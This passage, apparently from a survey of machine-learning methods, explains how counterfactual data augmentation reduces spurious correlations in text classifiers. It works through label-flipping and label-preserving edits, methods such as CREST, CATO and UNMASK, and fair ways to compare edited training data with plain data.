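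More likely, many of the edits failed. The program reverses the label even if the edited text doesn't support the new one, and Wang and Culotta don't report how often the text does support it. If a long review makes ten negative remarks and only one contains a word on the list, the review will still be negative after the swap. It then goes into the training set labeled as positive, like the reviews in the invented example that still said "mind numbing".

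A second drawback of a short word list is that the program can't flip a review that contains none of the listed words. If it could flip just half of the 100 invented reviews, the share of horror reviews that are negative would fall only from 0.8 to 0.6. Similarly, the weight on "free" moved only part of the way to zero, from −1.41 to −0.92.

### Letting a program find and rewrite the reason

In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) used neural networks both to choose which words to replace and to write the replacements. They used reviews that rate several aspects of one thing, such as the appearance, smell and palate of a beer. The classifier predicts one of these ratings, and the text about the other aspects is a spurious cue because beers that smell good usually taste good too.

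One network selects 10% of the words in a review, and a second predicts the rating from those words alone. A generator, one of two trained for each rating, then replaces the selected words with text that fits the opposite rating. In one review, "a bit of grain, fairly mild" became "caramel malt and toffee dominate the nose", while the descriptions of the bottle, colour and taste stayed the same.

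The selector will sometimes pick the wrong words, and Plyler and colleagues worked out how much of this the method can tolerate. Let $x_1$ be the right cue, $x_2$ the spurious one, and $\epsilon$ the share of reviews in which the program changes $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. In the combined data, marked $a$, the two cues predict the label as follows:

$$p^a(y \mid x_1) = \epsilon\, p(y) + (1-\epsilon)\, p(y \mid x_1)$$

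$$p^a(y \mid x_2) = (1-\epsilon)\, p(y) + \epsilon\, p(y \mid x_2)$$

In the invented reviews, $p(\text{negative})$ is 0.5 and $p(\text{negative} \mid \text{horror})$ is 0.8. Suppose the evaluative words point to the right label 90% of the time. If the program changes the genre instead of the verdict in 20% of the reviews, its edits are still worthwhile, because $p(\text{negative} \mid \text{horror})$ falls to 0.56 while the evaluative words still point to the right label 82% of the time.

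Plyler and colleagues count the method as beneficial if the spurious cue loses more information about the label than the right cue does. With these numbers, it stops being beneficial when the selector's error rate reaches about 26%. If "horror" had been as informative as the evaluative words, the limit would be 50%. A weaker spurious cue lowers the limit.

The researchers retrained the selector on the combined data and measured what share of the words it selected had also been highlighted by people. This share rose from 26% to 40% for the location of hotels and from 45% to 62% for the smell of beers. The method came first in six of seven comparisons. Unedited data did better in the seventh, which used reviews with weaker correlations between the ratings, where the researchers' theory leaves the least room for error. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of more than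 10 points for the hotels. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed for the hotels and rose by about two points for smell, so the method mainly improved which words the classifier used.

Replacing the selected words with antonyms did much worse in the same experiments. The overlap with human highlights was about 12% for both hotel location and beer smell. One reason may be that many of the relevant words, like "grain" or "caramel", have no antonym.

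Plyler and colleagues used human highlights only for scoring and trained without any human reasons. They chose their generators partly by how often the edits flipped the label according to their initial classifier, but they don't report that rate.

### Repeating the process

If the retrained selector is better than the first, it can produce better edits, which can train a better selector. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) repeated this cycle until the selections stopped improving, which took at most five rounds. They also dropped the generators. Their program replaces one whole selected sentence with a sentence selected from a review with the opposite label, preferably a review that the classifier labeled confidently and correctly.

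| Selected sentences that people also marked (%) | No editing | One round | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| Beer: smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 |
| Beer: palate | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 |
| Hotel: location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

These are averages of three runs. For smell the improvement is large and consistent, while for cleanliness there is none.

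Swapping sentences can make a review contradict itself. If the selector wrongly picks the sentence about taste, the result might be "This beer smells great. It smells terrible", with a negative label. Plyler and Chi show that this does less harm than it seems to, because it doesn't teach the classifier that bad taste means a bad smell, as making the taste sentence negative would have. They don't measure how often the swapped reviews as a whole deserve their new label, and they again use human marks only for scoring.

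In their analysis, the process converges on the right cue only if the first selector's error rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, each round makes the selector worse, until it uses the spurious cue alone. The method also assumes that the right cue is the most informative one in the data. In the invented reviews, a selector that at first mostly picked "horror" would treat genre as the reason and flip the genre instead of the evaluative words. This would erase the link between the evaluative words and the label.

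A developer can't tell from the process itself that this has happened. On restaurant reviews written by a language model, two of the three runs settled on food and the third on something else. A developer could guard against this by checking the first selector against highlights collected for a few hundred reviews, which would cost much less than rewriting thousands of them.

### Filling in the blanks

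Pretrained language models made it easier to write the replacement text. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) blanks out the words that matter most to a trained classifier and has T5, a pretrained model that fills gaps in text, fill the blanks with text that fits the opposite label. It chooses the words where a small change most affects the classifier's output. It uses only examples that the classifier got right, on the assumption that the classifier is more likely to have used proper evidence for those.

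T5 has no pairs of original and flipped texts to learn from. It practises on ordinary examples by restoring the blanked-out words $z$ from the remaining text $x - z$ and the correct label $y$. The risk is that it learns to ignore the label, because the remaining text often gives the answer away. The training loss therefore has a second part, which penalises T5 for restoring the original words when it receives a wrong label $\hat{y}$:

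$$-\sum_{\hat{y} \neq y} \sum_t \log\big(1 - P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x - z,\, \hat{y})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the token (roughly, a word) at position $t$ in the blanks, and $z_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. For the caption "A group of men riding bicycles in a line", one resulting edit changes "The men riding together", which follows from the caption, to "The men riding horses", which contradicts it.

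AutoCAD blanks out the words a classifier relies on, rather than words an annotator highlighted as the reason for the label. On sentence pairs with human highlights, the token-level F1 between the two sets of words was 0.46. Wen and colleagues then keep an edit only if the same classifier assigns it the intended label. Every kept edit therefore flips the classifier's prediction, but that isn't independent evidence that it flips the true label.

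*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) did measure this on edits from several programs, using a separate classifier. CREST also has T5 fill in blanks, but it chooses which words to blank out with a selector network that has to predict the label from a limited share of the text. It uses no human reasons either. The table compares its edits with those from the crowdworkers and two earlier programs: MiCE, which searches for the smallest edit that changes the label, and PolyJuice, which learned from human-written edits but isn't given a target label.

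| | Film reviews flipped (%) | Sentence pairs flipped (%) | Change to the film review (0 = none, 1 = total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 93.4 | 93.9 | 0.14 |
| PolyJuice | 36.7 | 41.8 | 0.45 |
| MiCE, smallest edits | 72.1 | 76.2 | 0.20 |
| CREST, 30% blanked out | 75.8 | 75.5 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% blanked out | 93.2 | 81.2 | 0.66 |

The judge got 2% of unedited reviews wrong, and it may itself mark down a positive review because the film is a horror film, so the crowdworkers' true rate could be above 93.4%. In a small study with two raters per task, people also found the crowdworkers' edits more valid and more natural than CREST's.

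On film reviews, CREST flips the label as often as crowdworkers do only when it blanks out half of the text, and its edited reviews then differ from the originals almost five times as much as the crowdworkers' do. The edit should change only the reason for the label, because changing other words can leave part of a spurious correlation in place. If "horror" disappeared from half of the flipped reviews in the invented set, for example, the share of horror reviews that are negative would be 0.6 instead of 0.5. When CREST blanks out 30% of the text, it keeps more of the review, but about a quarter of the edits don't flip the label.

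*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) deliberately allows larger edits because minimal ones tend to be simplistic, and it reports better results than with human-written edits in some settings. Larger edits bring more varied language into the training set, but they don't guarantee that every untouched word is balanced across labels.

Treviso and colleagues also tried discarding the edits that CREST's own classifier didn't assign to the intended label. This raised the success rate on film reviews from 75.8% to 86.4% with 30% of the text blanked out, and on sentence pairs from 75.5% to 96.4%. However, the filter can have the same bias that the edits are supposed to correct. Suppose a classifier tends to label horror reviews negative, and therefore rejects half of the 40 that an editor has correctly turned positive, while accepting everything else. The combined set then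 has 50 negative horror reviews and 30 positive ones, a negative share of 0.63. The 20 rejected reviews would have balanced the set at 50 each.

The training results fit this worry, although the differences are too small to prove it. A classifier trained on unedited reviews got 91.4% of the crowdworkers' flipped reviews right. Adding CREST's edits gave 91.6%, adding only the filtered ones gave 91.2%, and adding the crowdworkers' own edits gave 92.9%. CREST's edits also reached 92.9%, but only when Treviso and colleagues paired each edited review with its original during training. They penalised the classifier if it didn't base its predictions on the blanked-out words in the original and the new words in the edited version.

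### Asking a language model to name the reason first

Today, a developer would probably just ask a chat model to rewrite the review. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews and sentence pairs, using ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to change that label, and then labelled the edited text. In one condition, the model had to name the key words behind its label before editing them.

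Larger models flipped their own labels much more often. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Both model families date from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

Naming the reason first put more of the changes within passages that people had highlighted and kept the edits closer to the original text, but the model's own label changed less often. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the label changed most often when the model could still see its earlier answer in the conversation.

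The model provides the reason in this condition, although the condition resembles asking an annotator for a highlight. Kalyvas and colleagues used human highlights only to score the edits. They conclude that the naming step makes the explanations look more human but reflect less of what drives the model's decisions.

The lower flip rate could be less of a problem for someone who wants training data, because it counts changes in the model's prediction, not in the true label. A model that relies on "horror" can flip its prediction by turning the horror film into a romance without changing the verdict. That edit counts as a success, but it would be a mislabelled training example if it were given the opposite label. If the model instead rewrites "mind numbing" as "captivating" and still predicts "negative" because of the genre, the edit counts as a failure, even though it is the example that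 would correct the model. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't train classifiers on the edits, so whether naming the reason first produces better training data is still unknown.

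## Changing the rest of the text and keeping the label

Label-preserving edits, which don't change the reason for a label, can also break a spurious correlation. In the invented set of 100 reviews, "horror" appears in 40 of the 50 negative reviews and 10 of the 50 positive ones. Suppose an editor turns every horror film into a romance and every other film into a horror film, without changing any verdict. The originals and edited versions together contain 50 negative and 50 positive horror reviews, so "horror" no longer predicts the label.

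These edits don't weaken the valid cues. "Mind numbing" appeared in 30 negative reviews and now appears in 60, and still in no positive ones. But the edits only balance what the editor changes. If an actor's name is correlated with negative reviews and the editor leaves it alone, the correlation stays just as strong, whereas label-flipping edits would have prevented this. The developer therefore has to decide whether to vary everything that annotators haven't marked as a reason or only a single identified confounder.

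### Replacing the unmarked words

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, varied the unmarked words. They used the same film reviews as Kaushik and colleagues, and their method has five steps:

1. Annotators highlight the phrases that justify each review's label.
2. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, replaces a random 5% of the other words with substitutes that fit the context. The label stays the same.
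3. The developer trains a classifier on the originals and the altered copies.
4. A program lists the phrases that most affect the classifier's predictions. Annotators point out which of these aren't reasons for the label, and which real reasons are missing.
5. The program makes new copies in which it replaces the wrong phrases. For each missed reason, it adds the sentence containing it as a separate example with the review's label. The developer then retrains the classifier.

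In one review, the classifier had treated the film title "Soylent Green" as a sign of praise, so the new copies kept the praise but used the titles "Gang Orange" and "Village Spring". The substitutes in step 2 can be clumsy. For example, "I recommended this film a lot" became "I recommended you film a lot".

The annotators could highlight at most three consecutive words at a time and had to include any negation, as in "not great". They were not to highlight star ratings, because other websites use different scales. Lu and colleagues inspected the work and sent back 10.6% of the negative reviews and 7.6% of the positive ones.

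The experiments simulate a developer who has very few labels. Lu and colleagues drew 50 training reviews at random, made seven copies of each, and repeated this ten times. For the full method with human correction, they used 100 reviews and 700 new examples. They tested the classifiers on other film reviews from the same source (IMDb) and on four other collections: tweets, short film-review excerpts (SST-2), Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews.

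| Training data (accuracy in %) | IMDb | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.6 |
| 50 reviews, repeated unchanged | 86.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| 50 reviews, copies with any words replaced | 89.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| 50 reviews, copies with unmarked words replaced | 90.2 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 90.1 |
| 100 reviews | 88.6 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
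| 100 reviews with human correction | 90.8 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| 1,707 reviews and 1,707 human rewrites | 92.7 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 91.9 | 90.5 |

On three of the four other collections, the full method with 100 reviews did better than training on all 1,707. The largest gap by far was on tweets, at 9 points. But training on 50 plain reviews also did better on tweets than training on all 1,707, by 6 points, probably because a classifier trained on more film reviews adapts more closely to film reviews. Most of the 9-point gap therefore does not come from the highlights.

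Accuracy was between 0.4 and 2.4 points higher with copies in which RoBERTa could replace only words outside the highlights than with copies in which it could replace any word. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On SST-2, where the gain was largest, the standard deviation without protecting the highlights was 6 points. The two kinds of copies are also nearly the same, because annotators highlighted about six phrases per review, so replacing 5% of all words would change less than one highlighted word per copy on average.

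The human correction has somewhat better support. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly the classifier's predictions depended on highlighted phrases and on other phrases. The highlighted phrases accounted for 43% of this dependence with 50 plain reviews and 57% after the correction. Part of the increase could come from the 50 additional reviews.

Highlighting took 184 seconds per review, compared with about 300 for a full rewrite. Lu and colleagues calculate that their method is about 28 times as efficient as rewriting. Most of that factor comes from comparing 100 highlighted reviews with 1,707 rewritten ones, because highlighting is only 1.6 times as fast per review. Their calculation leaves out the time annotators spent checking the classifier's phrases.

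### Why random replacement leaves the correlation in place

Lu and colleagues attribute their results partly to the altered copies breaking spurious associations. The invented reviews suggest that random replacement hardly does this. If a program replaces 5% of the unmarked words, "horror" disappears from about 5% of the 40 negative horror reviews and about 5% of the 10 positive ones. Of the copies that still contain "horror", 80% are negative, as before. The share would change only if the program also inserted "horror" into positive reviews.

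Replacing a word in every copy, as in the human correction, only partly removes the correlation. "Soylent Green" still appears only in positive reviews, but the classifier is now also trained on the same praise without the title, so relying on the title helps it less. To remove the correlation completely, the program would have to put "Soylent Green" into negative reviews too.

Random replacement may instead help by adding noise, which makes it harder for a classifier to memorise a small training set. Lu and colleagues mention this explanation too, and it fits the finding that replacing any words at all helped on four of the five test sets.

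### One note in every caregiver's style

The alternative is to name the confounder and create versions of each example with every possible value of it. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called CATO. In its main application, a classifier predicts patients' conditions from clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so the classifier can learn to recognise the caregiver's writing style instead of the condition.

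In an invented example, a hospital has 100 ill patients, 100 healthy patients and two caregivers. Caregiver A writes the notes for 80 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones, and caregiver B writes the rest. For each patient, CATO adds the note that the other caregiver would have written.

| Notes in A's style | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
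| B's notes, rewritten in A's style | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The same happens to B's style, so neither style now predicts illness. If a quarter of the rewrites fail and keep the original style, the share for A's style is 0.575 instead of 0.5. The rewriting still removes most of the correlation, as long as it doesn't alter the medical content.

In the causal graph, the condition $Y$ influences $X^*$, the part of the note that concerns the condition. The note $X$ depends on $X^*$ and on the caregiver $C$. The condition and the caregiver are correlated, and this correlation may change in any way between training and use, while everything else in the graph stays the same. Feder, Wald and colleagues also assume that $X^*$ can be recovered exactly from the note.

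With $N$ patients and $K$ caregivers, CATO picks the classifier $h$ that minimises the average loss over every patient's note in every style:

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is an estimate of the note that caregiver $c$ would have written about patient $i$, and $y_i$ is the patient's condition. If the estimates were perfect and the data unlimited, this would equal the expected loss under $P_\perp$, the distribution for a hospital that assigns caregivers at random.

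By Lemma 1 of the paper, the best classifier for $P_\perp$ is minimax optimal, meaning that it has the lowest possible worst-case error rate across all assignments of caregivers. A developer should therefore want it, even though no real hospital assigns caregivers at random. Under random assignment, the caregiver's style adds nothing once $X^*$ is known, so the best classifier uses only $X^*$. Its error rate is the same for every assignment, because the assignment doesn't affect how $X^*$ relates to the condition. Any other classifier has at least as high an error rate under $P_\perp$, so its worst-case error rate is at least as high too.

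The guarantee covers only changes in who writes which notes. It does not cover a hospital with a higher rate of illness, because the graph keeps the frequency of each condition fixed. Strictly speaking, it does not cover a hospital with new caregivers either, although a classifier that ignores style should still do well there.

### How CATO estimates the missing notes

In their 2021 survey, Feder, Keith and colleagues warned that programs for rewriting text are generally not based on a formal analysis of how the data were generated. The CATO paper gives an example in which one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A program that learns this caregiver's style from the notes alone may add invented blood pressure readings to other patients' notes.

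CATO therefore uses auxiliary data, such as medications, lab results and vital signs, to separate caregivers' writing styles from differences between their patients. The developer needs these data only for training. The method relies on an assumption called strong ignorability. Among patients with the same auxiliary data, who wrote the note must be unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. Each caregiver must also have written notes about each kind of patient. Feder, Wald and colleagues use two methods to estimate the notes that other caregivers would have written.

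Matched prompting uses a language model to rewrite the original note in the style of caregiver $c$. The prompt includes notes that $c$ wrote about patients with the same condition and similar auxiliary data, which should make the model less likely to mistake a symptom for a habit of the writer.

Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, works with vectors that represent notes instead of with text. It requires an earlier note about each patient, and it assumes that similar patients' notes would change in the same way under the same new caregiver:

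$$x_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + \rho(c, m_i)$$

The vector $x_{i,\text{pre}}$ represents the earlier note, $m_i$ is the auxiliary data (including the earlier caregiver), and $\rho$ is the change. Suppose a matched patient's note went from (1, 1) to (3, 2) when caregiver A took over, a change of (2, 1). Adding this change to the first patient's earlier note, (2, 1), gives (4, 2) as the estimate of A's later note about him. Part of the change comes from A's style and part from how the matched patient's illness developed, so the match has to be close on both.

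Rewritten text can lose medical content. Since the real notes are confidential, Feder, Wald and colleagues use an invented note about a pneumonia patient with a history of hypertension as an example. GPT-4's terser version keeps the pneumonia but drops the hypertension. This does no harm when training a classifier to detect pneumonia, but the text would no longer support a label for hypertension.

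### Counting the rare notes more heavily

If the hospital has recorded who wrote each note, the developer could reweight the notes instead of rewriting them. Each note gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

In the invented hospital, A's notes about ill patients make up 40% of the data, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. A's notes about healthy patients make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.5. The 80 notes and the 20 notes then both count as 50, which removes the correlation. With unlimited data, this weighting leads to the same classifier as perfect rewriting.

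With limited data, a few heavily weighted notes can dominate the result. The number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the average squared weight, which is 1.56 here. If A instead wrote 99 of the notes for ill patients and 1 of those for healthy ones, it would be about 25. (The paper prints this quantity with the two distributions swapped, which would give 1.36 and 1.96 and hide most of the problem.)

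Lemma 2 bounds the error rate of a classifier trained with CATO. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \;\le\; \widehat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} D_c + \lambda$$

The square-root term shrinks as $N$ grows, however strongly caregiver and condition are correlated. But the bound also includes two penalties for bad rewriting, $D_c$ and $\lambda$, which don't shrink with more patients. The term $D_c$ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true notes in style $c$, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The term $\lambda$ covers any remaining mismatch between the best classifiers for the two, and Feder, Wald and colleagues expect it to vanish as rewriting improves. For long texts, $D_c$ could easily be large enough to make the bound useless, because generated notes may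 be easy to tell from real ones for reasons that don't matter to the classifier.

The comparison also leaves out the correlation's effect on the quality of the rewriting. Matched prompting needs samples of A's notes about healthy patients, the same rare notes that reweighting relies on. If there were only one, the language model would have to guess A's style from it. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for images, where good counterfactuals become harder to generate as confounding increases.

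Feder, Wald and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated data with eight "caregivers" and 600 training examples. They spoiled the edits by moving each example only part of the way to its new style. Even with edits that covered only about 20% of the distance, CATO beat reweighting under strong correlations. In a second simulation with more data, reweighting overtook these badly spoiled edits. Poor edits were therefore better than none, but they limited accuracy even when there was more data. The best result in the second simulation, with 1,999 examples and edits that covered 30% of the distance, was 84.9% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that saw only the relevant features.

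### Clinical notes and restaurant reviews

For the clinical tests, the researchers trained on MIMIC-III, a database of more than 2 million notes from one Boston hospital, and tested mostly on notes from other institutions. Their standard classifier was PubMed BERT, a version of BERT trained on medical abstracts. CATO with difference-in-differences raised its precision at identifying medical conditions in notes from elsewhere by more than 7 points and its recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. (Precision is the share of the classifier's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds.) CATO also did best at dividing notes from another hospital into sections. It did not improve results on notes from the training hospital in either task.

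A third clinical task was to find private details left in notes after names, dates and other known identifiers were removed. The table gives the classifier's F1, which combines precision and recall, for this task next to the accuracy on restaurant reviews.

| | Private details, training hospital (F1) | Private details, elsewhere (F1) | Reviews, original data (%) | Reviews, shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
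| Standard training | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 68 |
| Language model's examples without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80 | 62 |
| CATO | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84 | 75 |

The method beats reweighting by about 2 points in the private-details task, which is a small gain given that it needs auxiliary data and matched patients. However, examples that a language model wrote without matching helped only at the training hospital, so generating more data wasn't enough to protect against the shift.

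Feder, Wald and colleagues created a spurious correlation in real restaurant reviews by selecting them so that mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating at 0.72. They treated "mentions food" as the confounder. They gave GPT-4 each review along with another that had the same food and overall ratings but the opposite value of the confounder, and had it rewrite the first to match the second. A logistic regression then predicted whether the rating was high or low.

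CATO was 11 points more accurate than standard training on the shifted data and 1 point less accurate on the original data. When the researchers matched reviews by rating without requiring the matched reviews to differ in whether they mentioned food, accuracy on the shifted data was 70%, 5 points below CATO. Varying the confounder could explain this gap, which would support the theory. However, CATO had 2,537 generated reviews and this control had only 926, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

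### If nobody recorded the caregiver

CATO requires the caregiver's identity for every training note. If the hospital didn't record it, a developer could try to infer it from annotators' additional reasons. An experienced nurse might explain a label with "this was probably written on the intensive-care ward, where most patients are this ill". The developer could sort such reasons into categories, use these as the values of $C$, and have a language model rewrite each note to fit each of the other categories. This approach requires several assumptions beyond those CATO already makes.

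One requirement is that the reasons reflect the text and not just the label. Suppose an annotator knows that A writes 80% of the notes about ill patients, and she attributes a random 80 out of 100 such notes to A. A really wrote 64 of those 80, and 16 of the 20 she attributes to B. Both groups of sample notes are therefore 80% A's work, and a language model that imitates them will mostly write in A's style whichever caregiver it is supposed to imitate. If she does the same for the healthy patients, the share of A-style notes about ill patients stays at 80%. The annotator must therefore be able to recognise each caregiver's writing style.

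A reason that restates the label causes a different problem. If annotators write "severe case" only for ill patients, that category has no notes about healthy patients to use as samples. The developer can at least spot this by counting.

The named cause must also not affect the label. This rules out many good additional reasons, including smoking in the heart-disease example. If the annotator writes "he smokes" on the file of a thin patient with heart disease, a label-preserving edit would produce a thin non-smoker with heart disease. But only 10% of thin non-smokers have heart disease, compared with 60% of thin smokers, so most of these patients would probably have been healthy if they hadn't smoked. Keeping the label would teach the classifier something false. UV-DRO can handle this case because it changes only how much each real patient counts. Label-preserving edits suit causes that affect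 how somebody recorded the case, such as the ward, the scanner or the writer.

Finally, the annotators have to name every confounder that matters. Several confounders would multiply the number of versions of each text, and the auxiliary data would have to account for all of them. *CoBA* (2025) tries to counter several biases together by having a language model break a text into short statements and generate altered versions of them, but it doesn't use annotators' reasons to identify the biases.

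No published study appears to have generated counterfactual examples from free-text reasons treated as the confounder. Srivastava and colleagues collected suitable reasons but used them only to choose which populations to guard against. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a similar method for images, in which a teacher gives feedback on generated counterfactuals and the developer doesn't have to know the confounder beforehand. But the teacher reacts to changes that a program proposes, so they can't bring up a cause that never appears in those changes.

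### Finding the patterns without annotators

If a program could find the spurious patterns by itself, a developer wouldn't need reasons at all. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, attempt this for text classifiers. (This is Shashank Srivastava, not the Srivastava behind UV-DRO.) Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. One pattern is true if the second text of an entailment pair contains a negation.
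2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are clearly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and the system selects the ten best.
3. GPT-4o edits texts to remove each pattern while keeping the label, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still applies. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the system concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.
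4. The remaining patterns divide the training data into groups, and the developer uses a method such as reweighting to make the classifier less dependent on them.

UNMASK therefore uses label-preserving edits as a test, and doesn't train on the edited texts.

On MNLI, a large set of entailment pairs, the system reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The strongest pattern was that the two texts shared more than two words, which both classifiers took as a sign of entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava then tested BERT on HANS, a set of pairs designed to detect classifiers that depend on such overlap. The most successful training method raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, though with a standard deviation of more than 4 points. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa gained about 4 points on HANS.

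They also trained classifiers to recognise toxic online comments, where mentions of a religion or ethnic group tend to go with the label "toxic". BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. Its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. These results are good evidence that a program can replace human labels when the spurious feature is a set of recognisable words.

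But UNMASK cannot distinguish spurious patterns from valid ones. It classes a pattern as spurious if the pattern shifts the odds of a label, which is close to the frequency account that Eisenstein criticised. One of its ten "spurious" patterns for toxic comments is insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so training a classifier to rely on insults less could destroy a valid cue.

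The editing test should catch such mistakes, and Ravuru and Srivastava report that it did for film reviews. The statistical stage had selected words like "excellent" and "worst", but the system discarded them because removing them hardly changed the predictions. The predictions probably changed so little because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. An editor who removes "excellent" from a positive review has to leave or add other praise, which the classifier can use instead. For the toxic comments, the editor often removed several patterns at once, and taking out the insults may have removed much of the toxicity too. The researchers acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

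UNMASK also can only detect patterns that fit into a line of code, which Ravuru and Srivastava say rules out features such as writing style and topic. It would therefore miss most of what distinguishes caregiver A from caregiver B. Annotators could help with both weaknesses. Someone who knows the hospital might suspect the caregivers, and anyone could strike the insults from the list of ten patterns in a few seconds. Highlights like those that Lu and colleagues collected could automate the second task, since a pattern that annotators regularly mark as the reason for a label should stay in the text.

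## Whether counterfactual training data beats standard training

Edits can remove a spurious correlation from the training set, but they are only useful if the classifier then does better on data from other sources than it would have if the developer had spent the same effort on ordinary examples. Most experiments on this question test edits that flip the label. Below, "plain data" means examples as collected, and "edited data" means a mixture of plain examples and their flipped versions.

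### What a fair comparison requires

First, a fair comparison needs training sets of the same size. If a developer adds 1,700 edited reviews to the 1,700 originals, the set doubles in size, which usually improves the model regardless of what the new examples contain. *CORE* (2022), which tests a program that retrieves and edits texts, therefore adds the same number of examples under every method. One of those methods adds ordinary examples from the same source.

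Second, the two sets should cost the same. Film reviews usually come with a star rating, so a new labelled review is almost free, while a rewrite took a crowdworker about five minutes. For entailment pairs, somebody has to write the second text even for a new example, so Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, assume that an edit takes about as long as a new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020) varied the price for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and reports notable gains when an edited question costs 0.6 times as much as a new one. At that price, a budget for 1,000 new questions could instead buy 500 new questions and about 830 edits. According to Huang and colleagues, the BoolQ paper also found that when edits cost as much as new questions, edited data did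 no better than plain data and sometimes did worse.

Third, the test data must come from somewhere other than the editors. Flipped test reviews reverse every correlation the editors left alone, such as the one between "horror" and negative reviews. Anything that makes a classifier rely less on the unedited words can raise its accuracy on flipped reviews, even if it makes the classifier worse at everything else.

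Two experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, though run for other purposes, show that a model can improve on flipped film reviews while getting worse on Amazon reviews. In the first, they replaced 60% of the words that editors had left unchanged with random words and trained BERT on the resulting reviews. Its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 89.8% on flipped film reviews but fell from 76.2% to 67.6% on Amazon reviews. In the second, they produced half of the training set with a style-transfer program that rewrites sentences to reverse their sentiment. Compared with training on the same amount of plain data, this raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 12 points on flipped film reviews but lowered it by 8 points on Amazon reviews.

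### The case for edited data

The theoretical case comes from the causal graph in which a hidden factor $z$ influences both the evaluative words $x_1$ and the genre $x_2$, while only $x_1$ affects the label $y$. Kaushik and colleagues make every relationship linear:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The $u$ terms are independent noise. If a regression sees $x_1$ only with a measurement error of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, it gives genre the weight

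$$\beta_2 = \frac{abc\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_z^2(b^2\sigma_2^2 + c^2\sigma_1^2) + \sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2(c^2\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_2^2)}$$

where $\sigma_z^2$, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $z$, $u_1$ and $u_2$. With every quantity set to 1, this is the weight of 0.2 from the first section. An editor who supplies both verdicts for every film cuts the arrow from $z$ to $x_1$, which corresponds to $b = 0$. The numerator is then zero, so genre gets no weight however large the error is. If the writer's sentiment causes the words instead, the editor stands in for the same writer with the opposite opinion, and the link between genre and label disappears in the same way.

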